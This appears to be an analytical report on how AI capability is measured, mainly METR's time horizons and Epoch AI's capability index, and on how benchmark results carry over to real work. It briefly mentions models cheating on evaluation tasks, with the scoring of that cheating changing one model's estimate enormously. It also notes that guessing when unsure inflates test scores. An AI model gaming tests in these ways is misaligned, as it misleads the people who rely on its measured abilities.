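The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. α rises with the model's ability, and β is how much the log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length. This is the logistic curve that educational testers use, with human time as the measure of difficulty. At a 50% chance of success, the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so α = β log₂ t and the 50% time horizon is t = 2^(α/β).

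### The curve for Claude Opus 4.5

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on the first version of the suite, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two points determine the whole curve. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, which have a natural logarithm of 1.39, while a 50% chance means even odds, which have a logarithm of 0. Going from 27 minutes to 289 takes 3.42 doublings, so β is 1.39/3.42, or about 0.41, and each doubling in length cuts the odds of success by about a third.

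The chance of success changes slowly with task length. A one-hour task is 2.27 doublings shorter than the 289-minute horizon, and at 0.41 log-odds per doubling, the chance of success is about 72%. For an eight-hour task, which is 0.73 doublings longer than the horizon, it is about 43%.

The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a simpler model, in which an agent has the same risk of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. The chance of completing a task that takes t minutes is then 2^(−t/h), where h is the agent's 50% horizon in minutes, so the chance halves with every additional h minutes. Opus 4.5 has a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, so its 80% horizon under this model would be 93 minutes, more than three times the figure from METR's fit.

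| Human time | METR's logistic curve | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% | 94% |
| 1 hour | 72% | 87% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% | 32% |
| 24 hours | 28% | 3% |

Opus 4.5 failed at short tasks more often than a constant risk of failure per minute would suggest. One likely reason is that tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty for an AI. If some 20-minute tasks contain a step the model can't do, it will fail them despite their short length, and mixing these tasks with easy ones flattens the curve of success rate against task length.

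Nguyen and Fithian found a pattern that fits this explanation. When an AI attempted the same task several times, all its runs had the same outcome 83% of the time. If each run had succeeded independently with the probability given by the fitted curve, that would have happened only about 60% of the time. A model with a 50% horizon of five hours can therefore often do one five-hour task nearly every time and another almost never, rather than having an even chance on each. A user who has seen it fail a task twice has little reason to try a third time.

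The Decoder also noted that Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models, although its 50% horizon was the highest recorded. This can happen because METR's original method gives each model its own β. METR later tried a single β for all models in a research note, and Nguyen and Fithian confirmed that this version usually predicts results on unseen tasks better. With a shared β, the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons is the same for every model, so no model can be far ahead of another at 50% and level with it at 80%. Some of the odd shape of Opus 4.5's curve may therefore be noise.

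### Longer tasks and shorter doubling times

METR published its first task suite in March 2025 and reported that the best model's time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Most of the tasks took people eight hours or less, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that models were improving so fast that much longer tasks were needed.

METR (2026) released Version 1.1 in January 2026, with 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Opus 4.5's estimated horizon rose slightly, from 289 to 320 minutes, and the upper end of its confidence interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. The doubling time was 196 days for the full series from 2019, 131 days when the trend line started in 2023 and 89 days when it started in 2024. METR also warned that the trend was somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks.

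In March 2026 METR corrected its statistical modelling, which lowered its estimates of recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. A 20% reduction is about a third of one doubling, or little more than a month of progress at the current pace, so the correction matters more for individual models' horizons than for the overall trend.

The figures for models up to Claude Opus 4.6 are rounded and come from Lee (2026), *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. The figure for Claude Mythos Preview comes from *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR posts new measurements.

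| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

METR extended the suite again in November 2026, with tasks that should take people far longer. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate the new doubling time at 3.6 months, with a 95% interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months. At that rate horizons grow tenfold in a year, though the ends of the interval correspond to about fivefold and about fiftyfold growth. Estimates from earlier in 2026 were mostly around four months, well inside the 95% interval, so the drop to 3.6 months is not evidence that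 progress has sped up.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information, a technology news site, that GPT-6 Astra and other new models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The figure is secondhand and rounded, but it fits the trend. Going from 12 hours in February to 40 hours in September is 1.7 doublings in seven months, or one every four months. However, the February figure was very uncertain, so this agreement supports the trend less than it appears to.

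### Why the intervals are so wide

METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein, a METR researcher, wrote in a post that Lee quotes, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR needs some tasks that a model can do and others that it can't. Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had little evidence of the model's limits.

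The gentle slope of the curve makes this worse. Suppose a model has the same β as Opus 4.5 and solves 50% of eight-hour tasks, which gives it a horizon of eight hours. If it solved 60% of them, its horizon would be 16 hours, and at 70% it would be 34 hours. With only 31 long tasks, the standard error on a success rate of 60% is about nine points, so luck in the choice of tasks could double or halve the measured horizon. The real fit also uses the shorter tasks, which makes the estimate somewhat more stable, but a strong model solves most of those, so they add little information.

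In the table, Opus 4.6 has twice the horizon of GPT-5.2, which was released two months earlier. The jump impressed a lot of people. With that β, GPT-5.2 has a 40% chance of success on a 12-hour task and Opus 4.6 has a 50% chance. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could have been a statistical artifact.

METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable on the version 1.1 suite, so it gives only a lower bound for Mythos Preview. The interval around an estimate also leaves out some sources of error, such as the choice of how to score cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol's estimate was 11 hours under one scoring method and more than 270 hours under another.

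### How well METR knows the human times

METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks in version 1.1 and estimated the rest. Faisal reports that most of the human times in the November suite are estimates too. The newest models are therefore measured on the part of the scale with the least data from people.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects to METR's human testers as well as its tasks. He calls the testers "an exceedingly small, biased sample" of METR's own peers, and complains that METR has been less open about this than about its other limitations. The sample is certainly small, with around four attempts per task, some of them unsuccessful. METR's published data make it possible to estimate how much the sample distorts the results.

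METR's analysis treats the time a human needs for each task as exactly known. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty in these times and found that the confidence intervals on horizons became 14% wider. A systematic error in the times as large as the typical difference between one person and another would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 12 hours could be anything from 5 to 28. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 was already wider than that.

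Ignoring failed attempts also biases the times. If an engineer gives up after six hours, the task would have taken that person more than six hours, but METR's average includes only the people who finished, who are probably faster. Taking the failures into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, so in this respect METR's published numbers are too low.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, as expected if the errors are similar for tasks of all lengths. If every human time is too short by half, every model's horizon is too, and the number of doublings between any two models stays the same.

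An error that grows with task length would change the trend. The time horizon rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which is about 7.5 doublings in 35 months, or one every 4.7 months. If METR's times were right for short tasks but twice as long as they should be for the longest ones, the true figure for Opus 4.6 would be 6 hours and the doubling time would be 5.4 months. An error in the opposite direction is also possible, because METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger engineers, who would finish them sooner than the people who did the easy tasks would have. That would make the long tasks look shorter than they are and hide some of the growth. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and has asked METR for the data needed to check.

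### Whether twice the time means twice as hard

METR's formula also assumes that every doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this without fixing the shape of the relationship in advance. They estimated a difficulty for each of the 228 tasks from the results of 26 AI systems, then plotted difficulty against human time. The result was close to METR's straight line over most of the range, but between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI systems than shorter ones.

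Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart. The curved version predicted results on unseen task families better than the straight line by all 12 measures that Nguyen and Fithian tried. Much of the improvement in prediction came from AI systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for these systems fell outside METR's 95% intervals. Today's leading models have much longer horizons, so the correction mainly affects the earlier part of the trend.

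Nguyen and Fithian then plotted each system's ability score without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these scores were almost identical to METR's horizons, and closer to them than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons were. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of general ability at software tasks. This is a reason to trust the chart more for comparing two models, but not to take its hours too literally.

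The flat stretch suggests that the relationship between task length and difficulty may also change for longer tasks. Version 1.1 includes tasks of up to about 30 hours, and nobody knows in advance whether going from 30 hours to 100 makes a task harder for an AI by as much as going from 9 to 30 does. If the relationship flattens again, horizons will rise sharply with little real improvement, and if it steepens, they will appear to stall. When human times are estimated, it will be hard to tell a change in the relationship from an error in the estimates.

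### Artificial tasks

Witkin mainly objects that the tasks are contrived, and he quotes METR's own list of ways they differ from real work. An automatic grader can score all of them, which rules out most open-ended problems. None involves working with or competing against other agents. Few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few have severe consequences for a mistake. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers or threaten people's survival.

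METR had published that list itself. In its 2025 announcement, it also conceded that models could not reliably handle even fairly low-skill computer work, such as remote executive assistance, and that it was unclear how the measured gains corresponded to real-world effects. According to Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, one of the original authors has also answered the methodological critics and maintains that the paper's central findings stand. METR has responded more practically by changing the tests. In November, for example, it added tasks that require judgment and that software can't grade, and models did worse on them.

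Results from other kinds of task support part of Witkin's case. Nguyen and Fithian describe METR's attempt to apply the method to questions about videos, where the time humans took poorly predicted whether a model would succeed. METR itself doubted that the metric was sound for those questions. In 2026 Mertens and colleagues found a similarly weak relationship between task length and success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. If length doesn't predict success, the fitted curve may still have a 50% point for a model, but that number means almost nothing.

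On software tasks, though, the relationship is strong, and Witkin goes too far in doubting that we can learn anything substantial from the benchmark. Four years ago the best models could do tasks that take people about half a minute, and they can now do tasks that take skilled engineers at least a day. Errors in the human times couldn't plausibly explain such a large change. It is harder to tell how much of the improvement carries over to work that isn't set up to be graded.

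### What a 12-hour horizon does not mean

The 12 hours are the time a person would need for the task. A model with a 12-hour horizon may take 20 minutes or two days to finish it, and METR's estimate would be the same. The figure also doesn't mean that an agent can be trusted to work unsupervised for 12 hours.

A long 50% horizon also doesn't mean that a model is dependable on shorter tasks. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, notes that 50% is a low bar and that METR has no figures for 95% or 99%. The logistic curve can be used to estimate them roughly. With Opus 4.5's slope (β), a model with a 12-hour horizon would have an 80% horizon of about 67 minutes and a 95% horizon of about 5 minutes. Later models may fail less often on short tasks than this slope implies. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites an 80% horizon of 4 hours for Mythos Preview, a quarter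 of the lower bound on its 50% horizon. With a slope that steep, the 12-hour model would have an 80% horizon of about 3 hours and a 95% horizon of about 40 minutes. The 95% figures are extrapolations, and a few faulty tasks could lower them a lot.

The 12 hours is the time needed by a capable engineer who is new to the problem, not by the colleague who would normally do it. Naam notes that METR understood that an expert in the field might be much faster, with estimates of the gap as high as tenfold. At tenfold, a 12-hour task on METR's scale would take an employee who knows the code a little over an hour. This might partly explain why OpenAI's agents completed only 46% of research tasks needing two to four hours of human work, according to the company's estimates for October 2026 in *Research acceleration* (2026).

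The horizon applies to software tasks of the kind METR uses. Marcus gives the counterexample of a two-hour film that nobody has seen before. A person can discuss the plot sensibly after watching it, but a model with a 16-hour horizon in software might not be able to.

### Comparing cost instead of time

Time horizons also leave out what a success costs. A model may be able to do a day's work, but few people would use it for that if the computing cost $5,000. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a second measure that METR has proposed, the expenditure horizon. METR compares how much improvement an AI agent and a person can each achieve on the same problem for the same amount of money, counting labor, the cost of running the agent and the computing used for experiments. Agents tend to make cheap early gains and then slow down, so the person usually overtakes the agent as the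 budget grows. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which this happens.

METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible on fixed hardware. Since May 2024, volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 recorded steps. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and separately had an AI model estimate the effort behind each step. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at an assumed $150 an hour. The contributors had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work.

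Six AI models then started from the contest's record of March 2026, with up to $10,000 to spend on each run. The apparent gains by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, whereas people spending $10,000 at METR's estimated rate would have gained about 4%. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, which would pay for 22 hours of human work.

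Unlike the time horizon, this measure counts partial progress and doesn't require anyone to decide in advance how long the task should take. But it depends on the human cost, which METR considers very uncertain. The agents also started from code that people had already optimised heavily. If METR's 16 hours averages easy early gains with harder late ones, people would also have had to spend more than $2,500 on the next 1%, and the agents' expenditure horizons are higher than METR estimated. One contest can't show how agents would compare on other research, and METR ran it before the newest models were available.

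## Combined scores and uneven abilities

METR's time horizon comes from software tasks, so it can't show whether a model has also improved at biology or legal work. A score that combines many benchmarks covers more abilities. But a plain average would mislead, because 40% on a hard benchmark may show more ability than 80% on an easy one, and models rarely take exactly the same tests. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) deals with both problems by estimating each benchmark's difficulty along with each model's ability.

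### How many benchmarks become one number

The ECI assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark is

σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. This is the logistic curve that educational testers use for single test items, with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), but Epoch AI applies it to whole benchmarks. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If α is 1, a model 2 units above the benchmark should score 88%, and a model 1 unit below it should score 27%.

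Epoch AI estimates C, D and α together by finding the values that best reproduce a large table of scores. Suppose a model scores 88% on an old benchmark and 27% on a new one, both with α = 1. The model's ability is 2 units above the old benchmark's difficulty and 1 unit below the new one's, so the new benchmark is 3 units harder. A later model that scores 73% on the new benchmark is 1 unit above its difficulty, and therefore 2 units more able than the earlier model, even if nobody ran it on the old benchmark. Linking benchmarks this way lets Epoch AI compare models released years apart, even when they have no benchmarks in common.

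The zero point and unit size of Epoch AI's index are arbitrary. GPT-5 scored 2.7 when Epoch AI introduced the index and now scores 150, only because Epoch AI changed the scale (Lewis, 2026, *General capability*). Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on the new scale, so 20 points is the difference between it and GPT-5.

### Equal scores, opposite strengths

In a hypothetical example, three models take a coding benchmark and a contract-law benchmark of equal difficulty (D = 0, α = 1). Coder scores 88% on coding and 27% on law, Lawyer does the reverse, and All-rounder scores 57.5% on both. The best-fitting value of C is about 0.3 for all three models, which predicts a score of 57.5% on both benchmarks and is therefore accurate only for All-rounder.

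| Model | Coding | Law | Index from one benchmark of each kind | Index from three coding benchmarks and one law benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder | 88% | 27% | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Lawyer | 27% | 88% | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| All-rounder | 57.5% | 57.5% | 0.3 | 0.3 |

With one benchmark of each kind, all three models have the same index, although they would not be equally useful to a law firm. The last column adds two more coding benchmarks, on which each model scores the same as on the first. Adding them puts Coder 1.3 units ahead of Lawyer without any change in either model.

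The choice of benchmarks affects the ranking. Naam argues that because benchmarks need mechanical grading, they favor clear-cut tasks over the messiness of real work. An index made from such benchmarks may summarize them well and still miss a weakness that none of them tests.

### Why a point has no fixed size

The ECI has risen in a nearly straight line, while METR's time horizons curve steeply upward on an ordinary chart. Lewis argues that both charts show essentially the same progress on differently stretched axes, and that we can't determine from either one how fast AI is improving. Measuring that would require a scale on which one unit is the same amount of improvement everywhere, as one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming at any temperature.

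School exam scores don't show how much better one pupil is than another. If one pupil gets six questions right out of ten and another gets four, the first is probably better at mathematics, but nobody would say 50% better. Ratings based on wins and losses, such as Elo ratings in chess, do have a precise meaning, because a given gap in rating corresponds to given odds of winning. But the best chess programs now never lose to people, which would make the odds infinite, and few would conclude that the programs are infinitely better at chess.

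On the ECI, the logistic curve determines the size of a unit. When α is 1, going from 27% to 50% on a benchmark counts as one unit, and so does going from 73% to 88%. No observation shows that these are equal improvements. Other S-shaped curves could fit the scores about as well and would stretch some parts of the scale more than others. Lewis thinks this would change the gaps between particular models but wouldn't change the broad trend much.

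He thinks a bigger problem is that people design benchmarks to separate the models of their day. If models were improving more slowly but each new benchmark covered a narrower range of ability, scores could keep rising at the old pace. Researchers using the ECI can distinguish this from steady improvement only by assuming that every benchmark follows the same curve, apart from its position and steepness. Without that assumption, the scores show which models are better but not by how much.

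As a demonstration, Lewis replaced each model's ECI with its rank. The two correlated at about 0.97, so the charts looked similar. But rank is a bad measure of speed, because a company could make progress look ten times faster by splitting one large improvement into ten small releases.

Time horizons have a real unit, the hour, but it measures human work, not AI ability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 about 12 hours. If each extra hour were an equal gain in ability, the step between those two models would be larger than all the progress before Opus 4.5. Counted in doublings, which seems more sensible but is still a choice, the same step is about an eighth of the progress from GPT-3.5 to Opus 4.5.

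### What survives of claims about acceleration

Some claims about speed don't depend on the scale. If one developer's models take 12 months to go from 140 to 150 on the ECI and another's take 6, the second developer covered that range twice as fast. Stretching the scale would change the size of the 10-point gain, but equally for both developers.

If true ability is a smooth function g of the index, a sudden change in the index's pace also means a sudden change in the pace of true ability. True ability rises at a rate of g′ multiplied by the rate at which the index rises, and g′ is the same just before the change as just after it. If the index went from gaining one point a month to gaining two, true ability also doubled its pace at that moment. Gradual acceleration in the index does not imply that true ability accelerated, because a suitable g can turn a gentle upward curve into a straight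 line.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for changes of pace in four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, in which models write machine-learning code. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and checked how well each predicted later results, mainly over the following six months. Progress had sped up on the first three measures. The best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) and one for other models. Reasoning models started with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

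Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted the data almost as well as a sudden change did, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate. The agreement among three measures is also weaker evidence than it seems. Lewis suggests that a shared measurement flaw could explain why both the ECI and the time horizon began rising faster in 2024.

The most consequential claim of this kind concerns AI research itself. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the threshold has two conditions: that capabilities are improving, or will soon improve, twice as fast as they ever did for a sustained period before AI contributed much to the work, and that AI's contribution plausibly explains the change. Applying the first condition requires a scale on which "twice as fast"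 is meaningful.

Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside the company investigating the pace of progress, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They estimated that it had roughly doubled compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi gives a central estimate of about 1.9 times, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3, and adds that the case for a speedup depends on Anthropic's unreleased models. Someone looking only at released models can still argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and that its pace didn't lastingly change.

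The doubling compares points gained in the upper part of the ECI with points gained lower down. If a point near the top represented 30% less real improvement than one lower down, 1.9 would become about 1.3. It could just as well represent more, which would make the true figure higher, so the published range probably understates the uncertainty. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The finding is good evidence that scores on well-defined tests have been rising faster at Anthropic, but weaker evidence for any particular multiple.

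The choice of scale also matters when comparing charts. Marcus points out that Claude Mythos Preview, which caused alarm when it appeared on METR's chart, was close to the existing trend on the ECI. He takes this as a sign that its gains were mostly in software. They may have been, but plotting hours on a linear axis makes any recent model look like a leap, and the ECI behaves more like the logarithm of those hours. It would be fairer to convert the hours into doublings and then compare how far the model was above trend on each measure.

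### One ability or several

A single index makes the most sense when models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. Researchers test this with factor analysis, which looks for the smallest number of hidden variables (factors) that can explain why scores rise and fall together.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analyzed scores on twelve benchmarks, collected in July 2026 from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs many models on the same tests. Four of the benchmarks, including GDPval, imitate paid professional work or work with software tools, and Zhu wanted to know whether these "economic" benchmarks measure something that the others don't. Only 96 entries had scores on all twelve, and one model can account for several entries because the company tests it at different reasoning settings.

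Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. The standard rules for deciding how many factors to keep all supported just one. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the first accounted for 74.5% of the variation the benchmarks shared, and the economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own.

A correlation this strong can arise without a single underlying ability. In a school with pupils aged 5 to 15, shoe size and vocabulary go together because both increase with age. Similarly, newer models are better at most things because developers work on many abilities at once. Zhu found that release date alone explained about half of the variation in the first factor. After adjusting every score for release date, the first factor's share fell by 14.9 percentage points to about 60%, so release date explained part of the pattern but most of it remained.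 Zhu had decided beforehand that a 15-point drop would count as confirmation, and reports the result as a failed prediction.

Zhu then hid each economic benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven. Three factors predicted the hidden scores better than one did, but the improvement was under 4% of the scores' variance, and it reversed when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees. Three factors also predicted the eight non-economic benchmarks better, so a single index does seem to miss something, but what it misses isn't a separate ability for economic work.

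Other studies that Zhu reviews found different numbers of factors. Burnell and colleagues found three in 2023, using 29 models and 27 tasks, and Maimon and colleagues found eight in 2026, using 60 models and 44 benchmarks. Much of the difference comes from the rule each team used to decide which factors to keep, so there may be no single right number. In 2025, Epoch AI removed the general factor from benchmark scores and examined the variation that remained. The main pattern was that some models, most clearly Anthropic's Claude models, were relatively good at agentic tasks but weaker at mathematics and image tasks.

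The index is therefore a fair summary of how models rank on commonly used benchmarks. It is much less useful for choosing between two models with similar scores, because a buyer would need to know how they differ in ways the general factor doesn't capture. Factor analysis also cannot detect an ability that none of the benchmarks tests.

### The jagged frontier

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants access to GPT-4. It improved their work on many tasks, but consultants who used it were more likely to get the wrong answer on a problem chosen to be beyond the model's abilities. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Toner traces the term "jagged" to this paper, which Ethan Mollick co-wrote. The frontier is the boundary between what a model can and can't do, and it is jagged because tasks that people find about equally hard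 can fall on either side of it.

The leading models of 2024 answered about half of GPQA's specialist science questions but struggled to determine whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice. In an Anthropic experiment, Claude ran a small shop. It set prices and chatted with customers, but it turned down $100 for a $15 set of drinks and sold metal cubes at a loss because it hadn't checked what they cost. These examples are old, and current models may not make the same mistakes.

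More recent models have different weak spots. thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's finding that in biology, Claude Mythos 5.2 was very good at reviewing literature and doing computational analysis, but poor at judging how new an idea was or which technical details mattered. OpenAI reports that its research agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at one kind of programming.

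The most direct evidence on judgement comes from the tasks without automatic grading that Kinniment and colleagues used in METR's November 2026 update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an account in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) had already included a set of rated conceptual arguments among its five tests of Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

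The same account reports that newer models such as Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". This seems to conflict with the finding that no design was useful, but both may be true, since a design could meet a minimum standard and still not be worth running. The judgements come from a small group of specialists assessing work in their own field. They are the right people to ask, but their standards may be unusually high, and other evaluators can't easily repeat the test.

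The results also don't show that models have stopped improving at such work. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, a post on LessWrong, argues that steady progress can go unnoticed when people only accept or reject the result. Suppose an idea needs 60 points to be useful, and each model's ideas vary around its average with a standard deviation of 10. As the average rises from 30 to 40, 50 and 60, the share of useful ideas rises from 0.1% to 2%, 16% and 50%. A researcher who looks at 20 ideas from each model would probably see nothing useful from the first two and then a sudden breakthrough, although the average rose by 10 points each time. METR could check for this by asking its reviewers to compare designs from successive models instead of only judging whether they are good enough.

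### Why models are better at some tasks than others

Researchers most often explain AI's uneven abilities by pointing to automatic grading, which makes reinforcement learning much easier. A computer can run a program or check a mathematical answer thousands of times an hour, but the quality of a business strategy may take years to become clear. Epoch AI notes that the three measures on which progress sped up are concentrated in programming and mathematics.

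WeirdML is the exception. Software can score its results too, but a single straight line fitted progress on it best, which shows that easy grading isn't enough to make progress speed up. Models get only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't focused their recent training on working under such limits. If so, developers' priorities determine which automatically graded tasks see rapid progress. The evidence is thin, because Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models and could have missed a change of pace.

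Developers have commercial reasons to concentrate on coding, and they also have the training data for it. Public repositories contain whole projects, with their tests and the history of every fix. Few organisations publish anything comparable about how they settled a dispute with a supplier or why they dropped a line of research. Public training text probably includes many such decisions but little of the reasoning behind them.

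Some failures occur because the model lacks information it needs. Toner describes a colleague who manages research grants at Georgetown University. The job requires using several awkward computer systems, working with partly outdated guidance documents, and knowing whom to call for an exception. This work is less intellectually demanding than research mathematics, but nobody could paste all the necessary information into a prompt. A programmer, by contrast, can often give a model all the code it needs.

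Lost memory can have a similar effect, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3. Evaluators who find a surprising gap should therefore check what information the model received and retained before attributing the gap to its abilities.

Toner adds two causes that lie outside the model. In a laboratory, everyone wants the AI system to succeed, but a system that deals with the public may meet people who are trying to trick it. Some jobs that seem purely intellectual also depend on physical experience. A chemist may build a part, find that it doesn't quite fit and make another. An AI system that has never handled the equipment might not be much help advising the chemist by video.

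### Whether the unevenness will fade

Toner argues that models may keep improving while remaining bad at important things for a long time. She accepts that AI might eventually surpass people at most or all tasks, and that it could be very disruptive before then. But she thinks the order in which abilities arrive matters, and that people who extend a smooth curve to its end tend to ignore that order. Most of the causes she lists will not disappear just because models have more computing power. Someone would still have to tell a larger model which of the university's documents are out of date.

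One opposing view is that developers will build "drop-in remote workers", AI systems that can learn a job as a new employee does. Such a system could find the right documents and ask colleagues for help, so nobody would have to assemble the context for it. Toner also cites a chart by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that extends a line from GPT-2 ("preschooler") through GPT-4 ("smart high schooler") to an automated AI researcher. These labels are misleading because they imply that each model has the same range of abilities as the person it is compared to. GPT-4 knew far more than any high-school student and made mistakes that few of them would make.

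The general factor gives the optimists some support. If most abilities rise together, today's weak areas should improve as well, even if they stay behind, and METR's reviewers did see better evaluation designs within a year. That would be enough for many purposes. An employer who needs a grant administrator can use a model that is merely competent at that work, even if it is superhuman at coding. Unevenness matters less once a model is good enough at every ability a job requires, and models could reach that point years apart for different jobs.

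A stronger argument on the same side is that AI systems will automate AI research and then use it to fix their own weaknesses. Toner grants that this might happen. How plausible it is depends on which abilities AI research needs. If the research consists mainly of writing code and running experiments, AI systems could use their strengths to fix their weaknesses. If progress depends on choosing promising directions and recognising a worthwhile result, it needs the kind of judgement that models did poorly at in METR's tests. People could supply that judgement for a while, but they would then limit the pace of research.

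According to thezvi, METR's investigation at Anthropic found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. This supports the view that research can speed up despite uneven abilities, but outsiders can't assess the finding because Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the possible bottlenecks.

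## From test scores to real work

More open evidence on how AI systems perform in ordinary work comes from freelance projects, experiments with programmers and OpenAI's records of its own researchers. Models usually do worse at this work than their test scores suggest, though the size of the gap depends heavily on how people count successes.

### What a test leaves out

A SWE-bench item has a written bug report, a copy of the code and a fixed set of tests. Someone whose manager asks for "a more reliable training system" has to find out which failures matter, learn why colleagues built the system as they did, and avoid disrupting their experiments. Much of this isn't written down. The finished work also has to be easy for other people to read and change, which automatic tests rarely check.

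Kapoor and colleagues add that the training tasks used in reinforcement learning increasingly resemble benchmarks, and that leading evaluation platforms also serve as training platforms. A model can therefore become very good at test-like tasks without improving as much at other work. Training for a test can also make a model less useful. For example, guessing when unsure raises a model's score on a multiple-choice medical test, but a doctor using the model needs to know when it is unsure.

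Mistakes also have different consequences in real work than on tests. Suppose a task would take a person T hours, and instructing an agent and checking its work would take r hours. If the agent succeeds with probability p, and the person does the task from scratch whenever it fails, the person's expected time is r + (1 − p)T. Delegating saves time only if r is less than pT. For a three-hour task with a 46% success rate, instructing and checking must take less than about 83 minutes.

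This assumes the person notices every failure. If one task in 20 ends with an unnoticed mistake that takes 40 hours to repair, repairs add an average of two hours per task, which is more than the agent can save. Noticed and unnoticed failures are both scored as zero on a benchmark.

### Work judged by clients and experts

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects, worth a combined $144,000, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Evaluators at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, compare the agent's work with a professional's and judge whether a paying client would accept it. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the best agent's success rate rose from 2.5% to 16.1% in about eight months. Claude Fable 5 scored highest, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 with 8.3% and GPT-5.5 with 6.3%.

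The team also tried replacing its human evaluators with AI judges. The judges ranked the models correctly but gave Opus 4.8 roughly 21%, about two and a half times its real score and higher than Fable 5's real score. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a building, although its 3D model was flawed. To catch the flaws, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right software and inspect it, and current agents are especially bad at using such software.

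GDPval's 2025 results were much more favourable to AI. According to One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work*, professionals with an average of 14 years' experience designed the tasks, which take a person four to seven hours. Other experts compared AI and human work without knowing which was which, and the humans won only narrowly. Models lost mainly because they formatted their work poorly or didn't follow instructions exactly, rather than because they made factual errors.

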